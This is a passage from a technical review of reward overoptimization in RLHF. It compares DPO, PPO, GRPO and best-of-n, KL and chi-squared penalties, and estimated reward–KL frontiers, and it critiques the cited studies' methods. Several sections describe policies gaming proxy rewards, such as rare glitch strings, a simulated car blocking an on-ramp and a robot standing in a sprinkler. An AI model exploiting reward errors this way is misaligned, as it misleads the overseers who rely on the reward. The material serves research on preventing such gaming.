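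On all four datasets, the online runs generally had a higher win rate at a given KL and reached a higher peak. The gap was large for summaries and helpful dialogue and smaller for the other two. Each point was a checkpoint, and the offline points pooled runs with different learning rates, penalties and lengths, while the online runs all used one setting. Pooling raises the upper edge of the offline points, so the offline method did worse despite this advantage. The advantage was smaller than it looks for summaries, because the online setting came from earlier work that had tuned it extensively for that task.

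To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. This policy was trained on the same responses as the online one, but it did little better than before on three of the four datasets. Light shuffling did no harm. Performance seems to depend on each pair coming from roughly the current policy, a property that IS-DPO tries to imitate by reweighting.

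More recent comparisons match the methods on something other than KL. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained a model to adjust sound settings through conversation, and ran DPO and the online method GRPO at the same four values of β. At low β, DPO stopped producing output in the required format. GRPO did not, because its malformed outputs received an immediate penalty. The same β can leave the two methods at very different distances from the reference model. At β = 0, GRPO trains without a KL penalty, whereas the standard DPO loss is constant, so the policy would not change.

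*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) plots performance against KL for runs at four values of β, but only for DPO and two offline variants. One of these variants is the paper's own ε-DPO, which adjusts the penalty for each preference pair. The paper reports that ε-DPO reaches a higher peak performance than DPO, but claims that it makes better use of KL only when comparing it with the other variant.

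Theory does not settle which method performs better either. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs some cases where reinforcement learning on a reward model beats DPO and others where DPO wins. The outcome depends on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent the ideal solution. In one case where DPO loses, its policy stays at the reference policy, and online DPO does no better.

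### Which DPO claims hold up

DPO-type methods overoptimize even though they have no reward model. This finding has the broadest support because it holds across several losses and datasets, whether or not the evaluator also labeled the training data. IPO at 6.9 billion parameters is a partial exception.

The claim that DPO strictly dominates PPO holds only for the runs in the original sentiment experiment. Tang and colleagues got better results from online than offline training at equal KL, but they used IPO for both and fairly small models, so their experiments don't directly test DPO against PPO.

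IS-DPO prevents the late decline at low β, and its advantage on dialogue holds under a second judge. But the claim that it makes better use of KL remains unproven. A fair test would tune the learning rate for each method, take frequent checkpoints, and compare IS-DPO with standard DPO at checkpoints with equal KL divergence.

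## Other penalties and other distances: when KL is the wrong axis

Two policies at the same KL can carry very different risks, even when KL is measured perfectly. Making a very rare response occur occasionally adds little KL, and a reward model is often least reliable on rare responses.

### One overrated response

Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of −1. The proxy scores both kinds correctly. Once in a million responses, the policy writes a glitch string with a gold reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1,000.

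Raising the share of good responses from 50% to 70% takes 0.08 nats of KL and lifts both average rewards from about 0 to 0.4. Raising the probability of the glitch from one in a million to one in a hundred also takes 0.08 nats, but it lifts the average proxy reward to 10 while the average gold reward stays at 0. On a plot of proxy reward against KL, the glitch policy looks 25 times better. A plot of gold reward would show the problem, but KL alone can't distinguish the two policies because it is the same for both.

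More extreme glitches need even less KL. Raising a response's probability from ε to a small p adds about p log(p/ε) − p nats, and if its proxy reward is R, the average rises by about pR. A glitch with ten times the reward can therefore be ten times rarer in the new policy and still have the same effect on the average:

| Proxy reward of the glitch | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) |
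|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 0.0013 |

In every row the average proxy reward is about 10 and the average gold reward is 0.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like at a KL as small as you like. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0.

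The construction takes all responses that score above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. These responses average more than t, so the average score rises by at least about c. The KL is at most about (c/t) log(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average can't change much when the KL is this small, and it ends up no higher than under the reference policy.

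For such a proxy, the average of exp(r/λ) is infinite at every λ, so no tilted policy exists and the frontier is a vertical line at zero KL.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. PPO learns from the responses it samples, and it may never sample a response with a probability of one in a million. Best-of-n would need about 10,000 draws per prompt to return the glitch 1% of the time.

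Kwa and colleagues also proved that the gold reward of the tilted policy grows without bound as λ falls if the gold reward has no upper limit and the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward. Independence matters because it means that tilting by the sum of gold reward and error tilts each separately.

This theorem requires thinner tails than its statement suggests. Suppose the gold reward is normal with standard deviation 1 and the error is exponential with mean 1, which is not heavy-tailed. The tilted policy exists only for λ above 1, and its gain in gold reward is 1/λ, so the gain stays below 1 however large the KL divergence becomes.

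Independence is also a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of gold reward but is noisy only for mediocre responses (gold reward between −1 and 1). Selecting for a very high proxy reward then mostly selects noisy mediocre responses. The average gold reward approaches 1 (the paper gives 0) instead of continuing to grow, even though the proxy is unbiased.

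### Looking for heavy tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and 16,000 Llama 2 7B-chat responses with Starling. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens poorly represent what a language model writes.

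Because sampling can't reveal a glitch much rarer than one in 16,000, Kwa and colleagues also used a search algorithm, originally designed to find prompts that break a model's safety training, to look for token strings that Starling overrates. The best string scored only about 2.6 above Llama's average response, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats to gain 0.026 in proxy reward. That is more than 500 nats per unit of reward, compared with 0.008 for the glitch in the example above.

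These results give no sign that heavy tails cause overoptimization in current reward models, though a better search might find worse strings. They also do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed, independent errors would not produce them. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so that the features a proxy overrates tend to make responses worse.

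### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1.

It is 0.16 for the policy with 70% good responses and 100 for the glitch policy. The glitch policy's value stays at about 100 in all three rows of the table above, while KL falls by a factor of 64.

This is because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any score's average can change from π₀ to π by at most the score's standard deviation under π₀ times √χ². The glitch contributes a standard deviation of 1 in each row, so a gain of 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of about 100. The bound is useless if the standard deviation is infinite, as it is for some heavy-tailed distributions with a finite mean, so chi-squared divergence doesn't fully solve the problem either.

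Changing the distance can also reverse the ranking of two methods. With normally distributed proxy rewards, the tilted policy needs less KL than best-of-100 for the same gain in proxy reward. But its chi-squared divergence is exp(2KL) − 1, or about 540, while that of best-of-n is n²/(2n−1) − 1, or about 49 for n = 100. Best-of-100 never makes any response more than 100 times as likely, whereas the tilted policy has no such limit. Someone worried about rare, overrated responses would prefer best-of-n here, although it ranks lower on the KL plot.

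Penalties based on the two distances also lead to different policies. Under a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Under a penalty of λχ², the optimum is

π(y) = π₀(y) [1 + (r(y) − r̄)/(2λ)],

where r̄ is the average reward under π₀, as long as no bracket is negative. Probability then grows only linearly with reward. In the glitch example with λ = 1, this policy writes good responses 75% of the time and the glitch 0.05% of the time, for an average gold reward of 0.5. No KL penalty does nearly as well. If λ is below about 72, the KL-penalized optimum writes the glitch more than half the time. At λ = 100, the glitch's share is still 2%, and the penalty is so strong that gold reward rises by only 0.01.

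### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned the Cauchy–Schwarz argument into a guarantee about gold reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward across the reference policy's behavior, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

This holds because the standardized proxy reward equals ρ times the gold reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the gold reward. The remainder has a standard deviation of 1, so its average can rise by at most √χ², which adds at most √(1 − ρ²)·√χ² to the average proxy reward. Any further gain must come from gold reward.

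In the glitch example ρ is 0.71. The standard deviation is √2 for the proxy reward and 1 for the gold reward, so the glitch policy's proxy gain of 10 becomes 7.07. With all gains in standard deviations, the guarantee gives these values:

| Policy | KL (nats) | χ² | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Guaranteed gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% good responses | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1% glitch | 0.08 | 100 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 |
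| Best policy for proxy reward minus χ² | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The guarantee is exact for the glitch policy but reflects none of the first policy's improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that, for some proxies of any given correlation, no policy has a positive guarantee even though better policies exist. The bound is therefore more useful for designing a penalty than for testing a finished model. Maximizing it means maximizing proxy reward minus σ√(1 − ρ²) · √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation.

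### Actions and visited states

The same theorem covers agents that take many steps, if χ² compares the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the policies' choices in each situation, and small differences in choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step made choices close to the original policy's, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalties on choices alone can't, in general, rule out a loss of true reward. Their method trains a second network to distinguish the situations and actions of the two policies, and derives the penalty from its output.

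For a chatbot that writes one response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the policy doesn't influence which prompt it gets. They can differ for agents that hold conversations or use tools.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran experiments in five environments:

- In a traffic simulation, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, a car under the policy's control blocks an on-ramp so that traffic on the highway can go faster.
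- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- In the diabetes simulation, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.
- The language-model environment reuses the reference policy of Coste and colleagues, with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model.

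The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best coefficient for each penalty (traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands):

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, visits | χ², visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
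| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.32 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

(For the KL penalty on visits in the grid world, the paper's summary table gives 6.86, but its full results include 7.32 at another coefficient.)

Penalizing visits clearly helped in the diabetes simulation and the grid world. Chi-squared had a large advantage over KL only in the grid world. In the pandemic simulation, KL did better when the penalty covered visited states but not actions, scoring −10.24 to chi-squared's −10.68. The medians also don't show failed runs. In the traffic simulation, a KL penalty on visited states had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five seeds must have scored far below that median.

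These experiments compare penalties at chosen strengths. None of them plots reward against either distance, so they don't show which distance better predicts when overoptimization starts.

### Choosing the coefficient with the true reward

Each figure in the table comes from the coefficient that gave the highest true reward. Developers who need a proxy can't measure true reward freely enough to choose the coefficient this way.

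Choosing the best setting for each method inflates the results of methods with more settings, just as extra checkpoints raise the upper edge of a plot. If all settings are equally good and errors are normally distributed, the best of 7 measurements is 1.35 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 14 is 1.70 too high. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 13 or 14 coefficients for KL and 7 for chi-squared in the four simulations, so this effect worked against their own method. They tried nine for each penalty in the language-model experiment.

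More seriously, a best-case figure hides how easily a penalty can go wrong. In the diabetes simulation, the chi-squared penalty on visits scored about −47.5 at its best coefficient. At five times that coefficient it scored −113.3, far worse than the starting policy. A developer who picked the larger coefficient could not have detected the problem from the proxy reward.

A fair comparison would choose coefficients without using the true reward of the environment being tested. One way is to set each coefficient to the same multiple of the proxy's standard deviation in every environment. Laidlaw and colleagues published results for every coefficient, so we can try this. For chi-squared on visits, multiples of 0.1 and 0.2 both beat the starting policy's median in all four simulations, although the margin in the pandemic simulation at 0.2 was within the noise. For KL on visits, no multiple they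 tested worked in all four, because multiples large enough for the grid world were too large for the diabetes simulation. This is better evidence for chi-squared than the best-case table, even though the multiples come from the same results.

Another option is to tune every method with the same limited number of gold labels and the same number of settings, then measure each method's chosen setting on new seeds and prompts.

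### The language-model result

At their best coefficients, the chi-squared and KL penalties differ by 0.13 in gold reward for the language model, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL seeds. They differ more in how many coefficients beat the starting policy, with five of nine for chi-squared and two of nine for KL. But these counts depend on the range of coefficients tested for each penalty, since a strong enough penalty keeps any policy close to the starting one.

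The KL baseline may also have been weaker than an ordinary KL penalty. According to the paper, the training loss used the k3 estimator for the KL penalty, and the gradient of k3 is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀‖π). For the glitch policy, that divergence is only 0.01 nats. By the same reasoning, the gradient of the paper's chi-squared loss is that of KL(π₀‖π) plus half the chi-squared divergence. If the code matches the printed formulas, the experiment shows that adding a chi-squared term to a reversed KL penalty helps, but it doesn't test the ordinary KL penalty.

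A second evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, revealed a failure that barely showed in the gold reward. It compared each trained model with the starting model. The chi-squared models won 52.0% to 54.0% of comparisons, depending on the seed. The KL models won a median of 51.5%, but one won only 11.9%. Given the median and spread of the gold scores, that model's gold reward can't have been much below 16.1, close to the starting model's 16.37.

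### Capping the proxy reward

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constrained RLHF, which limits the proxy reward rather than the distance. Researchers first run experiments to find the proxy reward beyond which gold reward falls, then train a policy to stay below that threshold while minimizing its KL from the reference policy.

Finding the threshold requires gold scores throughout a training run, so the method depends on the true evaluator just as the best-coefficient tables do. It therefore needs to beat two baselines that use the same gold scores, an unconstrained PPO run stopped at its peak and a KL-penalized run with its coefficient chosen using those scores.

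Reaching a proxy threshold also doesn't determine a policy's gold reward. In the glitch example, a policy can reach a proxy reward of 0.4 by writing good responses 70% of the time. But the policy that reaches 0.4 with the least KL writes the glitch in 0.04% of its responses and hardly changes anything else. Its KL is about 0.002 nats, and its gold reward is below 0.01.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports a similar result for constrained RLHF, which it tested as a baseline. The constraint held the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. The paper's own method, BSPO, learns which next tokens are plausible in the reward model's training data and penalizes responses that contain others, instead of penalizing distance. When a response contained only plausible tokens, the proxy and gold models agreed on how it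 compared with the initial model's response 75.9% of the time. For other responses, they agreed 58.1% of the time.

This difference supports the idea that risk depends on where a policy moves as well as how far. But it probably overstates the effect of unfamiliar tokens, because those responses became more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to learn to write what the proxy overrates.

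### A chi-squared version of DPO

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) brings the chi-squared penalty to training on preference pairs. Its method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio z = π(y)/π₀(y) in the DPO loss with

φ(z) = z + log z,

and clips the resulting differences to a fixed range. This corresponds to a penalty on KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. Suppose that one response's reward exceeds another's by 10β, and that the probability of the lower-scoring one has not changed. DPO fits this difference by making the better response 22,000 times as likely as before. In χPO, a factor of 8.8 is enough. For ratios near zero the logarithm dominates, so χPO limits how far a response's probability can rise but hardly limits how far it can fall.

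*SquareχPO* (2025) explains that χPO's error bound depends on how well the data cover a single comparison policy, while DPO's depends on coverage of every policy it could choose, including those that favor responses nobody rated. χPO can therefore compete with a good policy as long as the dataset covers that policy well.

The new formula alone does not prevent probability from moving to unrated responses. If the data only compare two of three possible responses and each wins once, the χPO loss is the same for any policy that treats those two equally, just as with DPO. The guarantee depends on having enough data from the reference policy that a common response is unlikely to be missing.

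The experimental evidence is mixed: in the dialogue comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, χPO beat ordinary DPO on only one of four measures.

### A reference that moves

A penalty can also keep KL and change the policy from which it measures distance. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, introduced DAR, which penalizes distance from both the initial policy π₀ and the current policy π_t:

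β [ α KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t) ].

Up to a constant, this equals β times the KL divergence from a single blended reference proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α). With α = 0.1, the value in most of the experiments, the blend is much closer to the current policy than to π₀. As training proceeds, the blend moves away from the starting point along with the policy.

He and colleagues compared methods by varying β for each one and plotting reward against KL. For DAR, they plotted the blended distance, which is much smaller than the KL from the initial policy. Suppose a policy has moved 20 nats from the start and training has nearly settled, so that π and π_t are almost the same. With α = 0.1, the weighted sum of the two divergences is about 0.1 × 20, or 2 nats. If they plotted the KL from the normalized blend instead, the value is even smaller, at α² × 20, or 0.2 nats, for normal distributions of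 equal width. A baseline that had moved equally far would appear at 20, so DAR's curve would lie to the left of the others even if its policies were identical to theirs.

In theory, DAR can't improve on the true frontier. If each round reaches its exact optimum and the reward's scale stays fixed, a round moves a policy with tilt s, proportional to π₀ exp(sr), to a tilt of (1 − α)s + 1/β. This is natural gradient training with a step size of 1/β and an ordinary KL penalty of αβ. Every policy along the way is a tilted policy, and they converge to the one with λ = αβ. Any real advantage must come from getting closer to the frontier than other algorithms do.

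The plot has other weaknesses. He and colleagues fitted second-order polynomials to the points and marked the peak of DAR's curve, but they tested only four values of β for DAR. With one point per value, a polynomial with three coefficients leaves only one degree of freedom for checking the fit. A parabola also always has a turning point, even when the data don't. For example, a parabola fitted to √(2KL) at 1, 2, 4 and 8 nats peaks at 11.5 nats, although √(2KL) keeps rising. The vertical axis shows scores from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which also supplied the training rewards, so the plot can't show overoptimization.

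Re-plotting would not require new training if the checkpoints still exist. For each checkpoint, He and colleagues would sample responses and sum the log-ratios against the initial policy over each response, using the same prompts and estimator for every method. If they logged the two divergences separately, the first is already the right horizontal coordinate. The vertical axis should show scores from an evaluator that was not used in training.

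The win rates don't depend on the axis. GPT-4-Turbo preferred DAR's responses to the initial policy's in 92.4% of comparisons, averaged over three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO, the best baseline. DAR also led with a different base model and GPT-5.1 as the judge, by 82.6% to 76.7% for RLOO. He et al. searched up to 20 combinations of α and β for DAR, but only five or six settings for each of these baselines. Picking the best of 20 settings rather than the best of five would raise the win rate by about 0.7 standard errors through chance alone, which is less than one percentage point here. That could explain DAR's 0.3-point lead over GRPO on harmlessness in the first comparison, but not its 15-point lead on summaries.

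DAR may have won by moving further from the initial policy. Lower values of α gave higher scores and longer responses. At α = 0, with no regularization toward the initial policy, responses became needlessly long and 8% of them never ended.

### What holds when the distance changes

Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL can't guarantee safety for every possible reward model. Their measurements suggest that the reward models they tested don't have the heavy tails the theorem requires, so the theorem is more a warning about future rewards than an explanation of past overoptimization.

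Laidlaw and colleagues' argument for basing the penalty on visited states is strongest when an agent's actions change what it encounters next, and it doesn't apply to chatbots that answer single prompts. Their guarantee for the chi-squared penalty holds in both settings. For language models, the evidence that this penalty works better than KL in practice comes from one small policy and a doubtful KL baseline.

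Constrained RLHF has not yet been shown to outperform baselines with the same access to gold scores. Two outside judges rated DAR's models better, but the claim that DAR gets more reward per nat is unsupported until its points are plotted on the same axis as the others.

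## Frontiers computed without training: two 2026 studies and a null result

The frontier depends only on the reference policy and the reward model, so researchers can estimate it before they train anything. Ziegler and colleagues did so in 2019 for a small model and a sentiment classifier. Two studies from 2026 apply the idea to larger models. One measures how far best-of-n, PPO and GRPO fall short of the frontier, and the other examines how much gold reward a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons.

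### Reweighting the reference policy's responses

The tilted policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/λ). To imitate it without training, draw n responses from the reference policy, score them with the reward model, and give response i the weight

w_i = exp(r_i/λ) / Σ exp(r_j/λ).

The weighted average of the scores estimates the tilted policy's reward. The estimate of its KL is

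Σ w_i log(n w_i),

which compares the weights with equal weights of 1/n. The same n responses serve for every λ, so one batch of samples gives the whole frontier.

Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, their weights are 0.07, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.53. The average reward rises from 1 to 1.46, at an estimated KL of 0.22 nats. With λ = 1/2, the average reward is 1.76 and the estimated KL is 0.66 nats.

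If the weights are computed from the proxy reward and used to average the gold reward, the result is the gold reward of the policy that is optimal for the proxy. The resulting overoptimization curve doesn't depend on the path a training algorithm takes.

### A formula that contains the square-root law

The exact formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues give for the tilted policy's gain has a short proof. For the tilted policy q, log(q(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/λ − log Z. Averaging this over responses from q, and then over responses from π₀, gives

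KL(q‖π₀) = E_q[r]/λ − log Z

−KL(π₀‖q) = E_π₀[r]/λ − log Z.

Subtracting the second line from the first and multiplying by λ leaves

E_q[r] − E_π₀[r] = λ( KL(q‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖q) ).

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The formula agrees with the square-root law for normal rewards, as the first section showed, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues present it as a replacement for that law.

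The formula and the square-root law give different results when rewards are not normal. For the toy summarizer in the first section, tilting with λ = 1/6 gives divergences of 4.48 and 4.29 nats. Multiplying their sum by λ gives 1.46, the actual gain in proxy reward. The square-root law, with the proxy's standard deviation of 0.40, gives 1.21.

On its own, the formula doesn't predict the gain at a given KL, because it also needs λ and the divergence in the other direction. Both depend on a policy that nobody has trained yet. A second theorem gets around this. For any score s, the tilted policy's average is E_π₀[s exp(r/λ)]/Z, so its gain is

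Cov( s, exp(r/λ)/Z ),

where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the covariance and Z from samples, and the results are identical to those from the weights above. The same covariance underlies their theorem on averaging reward models.

### Fifty-six training runs against the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran experiments on two tasks. For summarization, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy summarized Reddit posts and a reward model of the same size scored the summaries. For safety, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model answered prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful answers, and another 7-billion-parameter model scored the answers.

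They estimated the frontier from 10,000 responses per prompt, with λ between 0.01 and 10. For best-of-n, they took n up to 10,000 and used the KL estimator of Beirami and colleagues. The PPO and GRPO points were checkpoints. Each algorithm had 13 runs on safety and 15 on summaries, with different settings, and the main plots showed one selected run of each. The highest gains within the plotted range of KL were:

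| | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| GRPO, average of all runs | 2.025 | 0.247 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| PPO, average of all runs | 1.621 | 0.129 |

In the plots, best-of-n was on or near the limit at every KL, while PPO and GRPO were well below it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues took this as a sign of a structural limitation in current reinforcement learning methods.

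Choosing the best run and taking each run's highest checkpoint both favor PPO and GRPO, so neither choice can explain the shortfall. Even with both advantages, the best GRPO runs reached 77% and 73% of the limit, and the best PPO runs reached 75% and 55%. On summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two highest PPO runs out of the main plot because they were noisy. The next highest run reached 0.187, or 48% of the limit, so omitting those two runs made PPO look somewhat worse but didn't create the gap.

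The evidence that the limitation is structural is weaker, because the shortfall could come from short training or fixable details of the algorithms. Longer training closed most of a similar gap for Ziegler and colleagues. Checkpoints trace the frontier only under idealized natural gradient training, and GRPO's usual k3 penalty leads to a different optimum.

Sampling temperature may also have affected the comparison. Most of the PPO runs have a listed T, presumably the temperature, below 1. If the frontier's samples came from the reference policy at temperature 1, the two curves started from different policies.

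The vertical axis shows the reward that the algorithms were trained on. Best-of-n's position near the limit therefore means it exploits the reward model efficiently, including its errors. The plots have no separate evaluator, so they can't show which method produces better answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could have used their covariance formula to add a gold curve for the tilted policy.

### How far 10,000 samples reach

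The KL estimate from reweighting n responses can't exceed log n. It reaches this limit when one response has all the weight, which is the most unequal weighting possible. For 10,000 responses, the limit is 9.21 nats. The plots of Monteiro Paes and colleagues end at 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summaries.

These endpoints mostly reflect the number of samples and the smallest λ. If rewards are roughly normal, the gains in the table imply standard deviations of about 0.72 for safety and 0.10 for summaries. Reweighting 10,000 such scores with λ = 0.01 would give a KL divergence of about 9.1 nats for safety and 8.2 nats for summaries. The summary curve ends at a lower KL divergence because its top scores are closer together, so samples just below the best one keep some weight.

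*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, under fairly general conditions, accurate reweighting requires about exp(KL) samples. At 9.14 nats, that is about 9,300 per prompt, which leaves almost no margin. Accuracy also improves slowly beyond this threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the theorem and derives an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

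*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) offers a simple check, the effective sample size n/exp(KL), with KL estimated from the weights. It is 1.07 at the right-hand end of the safety plot and 3.5 at the right-hand end of the summaries plot, so the ends of the two frontiers are effectively estimated from about one and four responses per prompt, respectively. An effective sample size of 100 would require stopping at a KL of 4.6 nats.

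Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise in the frontier but not its bias, which is always downward. The frontier at a given KL is the minimum over λ of λKL + λ log Z. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, and so is the minimum of several noisy quantities. With normal rewards of standard deviation 1, the bias at the end of the estimated frontier is:

| Samples per prompt | Largest KL estimate (nats) | Estimated gain there | True limit at that KL |
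|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

The estimated gain in each row is the expected maximum of n scores, which is also the gain of best-of-n. But best-of-10,000 has a KL of only 8.21 nats, so it would appear above the estimated limit, even though no policy can exceed the true limit. The true limit at 8.21 nats is 4.05, and best-of-10,000 reaches 95% of it. The ratios of 98% and 99% in the table of results are probably too high for the same reason.

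Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that 10 or 100 samples give a frontier that is too low and too short. They recommend about 1,000, because the resulting curve nearly overlaps the one from 10,000 over most of the range. However, a curve from 1,000 samples can't extend beyond 6.91 nats, so it misses the last one or two nats of either plot.

A better estimator would not remove the restriction if it used samples alone. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on KL estimated from N samples cannot exceed the order of log N if it must hold with high confidence for every distribution. This problem does not arise for trained policies because they provide the probability of each response, so a few hundred samples can be enough to measure a KL of 30 nats.

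The bias makes the shortfall of PPO and GRPO look smaller than it is, since the true limit is higher than the estimate.

### Sharing a KL budget among prompts

Reward–KL plots show averages over prompts, so a method can use more KL on some prompts than on others. Mroueh limits the average KL and finds that the best policy uses the same λ for every prompt, where λ is the slope of each prompt's reward–KL frontier, or the reward gained per additional nat. If the slopes differed, moving some KL from a prompt with a lower slope to one with a higher slope would raise the average reward.

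Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, study a related problem, in which a model has k attempts to pass a test. They constrain how varied and how plausible the samples are. The weights on these constraints are the same for every prompt if the constraints are pooled over prompts, and are set separately for each prompt if the constraints are separate.

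With normal rewards and one λ, a prompt's KL is σ²/(2λ²), so a prompt whose rewards are spread three times as widely gets nine times the KL. Best-of-n with the same n for every prompt gives each the same KL, as long as responses don't repeat or tie. Suppose prompt A has σ = 1, prompt B has σ = 3, and the average budget is 2 nats:

| Method | KL on A | KL on B | Gain on A | Gain on B | Average gain |
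|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, one λ | 0.40 | 3.60 | 0.89 | 8.05 | 4.47 |
| Tilted, equal KL | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Best-of-19 on both | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 5.53 | 3.69 |
| Best-of-3 on A, best-of-98 on B | 0.43 | 3.60 | 0.85 | 7.50 | 4.17 |

Equal n reaches 83% of the limit, and choosing n separately raises this to 93%. Choosing separately uses KL more efficiently but takes more computation, because it requires 101 responses instead of 38.

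When rewards are normally distributed, the usual version of GRPO also gives every prompt the same KL at the optimum. It divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation σ, which makes the effective λ proportional to σ. This could explain part of GRPO's shortfall in the tests of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, whose frontier uses one λ for all prompts.

The right-hand end of their plots can't show how much best-of-n loses by using the same n for every prompt. As λ shrinks, every prompt's KL estimate approaches the same cap of log n, so the estimated frontier also divides KL almost equally among prompts. The middle of the curve is a better test, and best-of-n stayed close to the limit there too, which suggests that reward spreads varied less in these datasets than in the example.

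Using the same λ for every prompt is best only for the score being optimized. Suppose the wide spread on prompt B is mostly error, so that the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and independent normal error makes up the rest. The average gold gain is then 0.89 with one λ and 1.33 with equal KL, because one λ puts most of the KL budget on prompt B, where the proxy is least reliable. Equal n can therefore be the safer choice even though it is lower on the proxy plot.

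### How gold reward grows with comparisons

Aouad and colleagues apply reweighting to gold reward. Their question is how the gain depends on both the KL budget K and the number of comparisons M behind the proxy. In their theory, responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no policy can gain more than

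σ√( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The part that depends on K is the ceiling from the first section. The part that depends on M comes from counting the responses in the comparisons. The data contain no information about a response that appears in no comparison, so its expected reward is the mean, and a policy can gain only by choosing among responses that do appear. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average.

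Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this ceiling by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. For large budgets, choosing from this ranking gains about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). This is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling, because log √M is half of log M.

The experiment used 1,000 training prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 600 responses to each prompt from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and proxies of three sizes were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of them.

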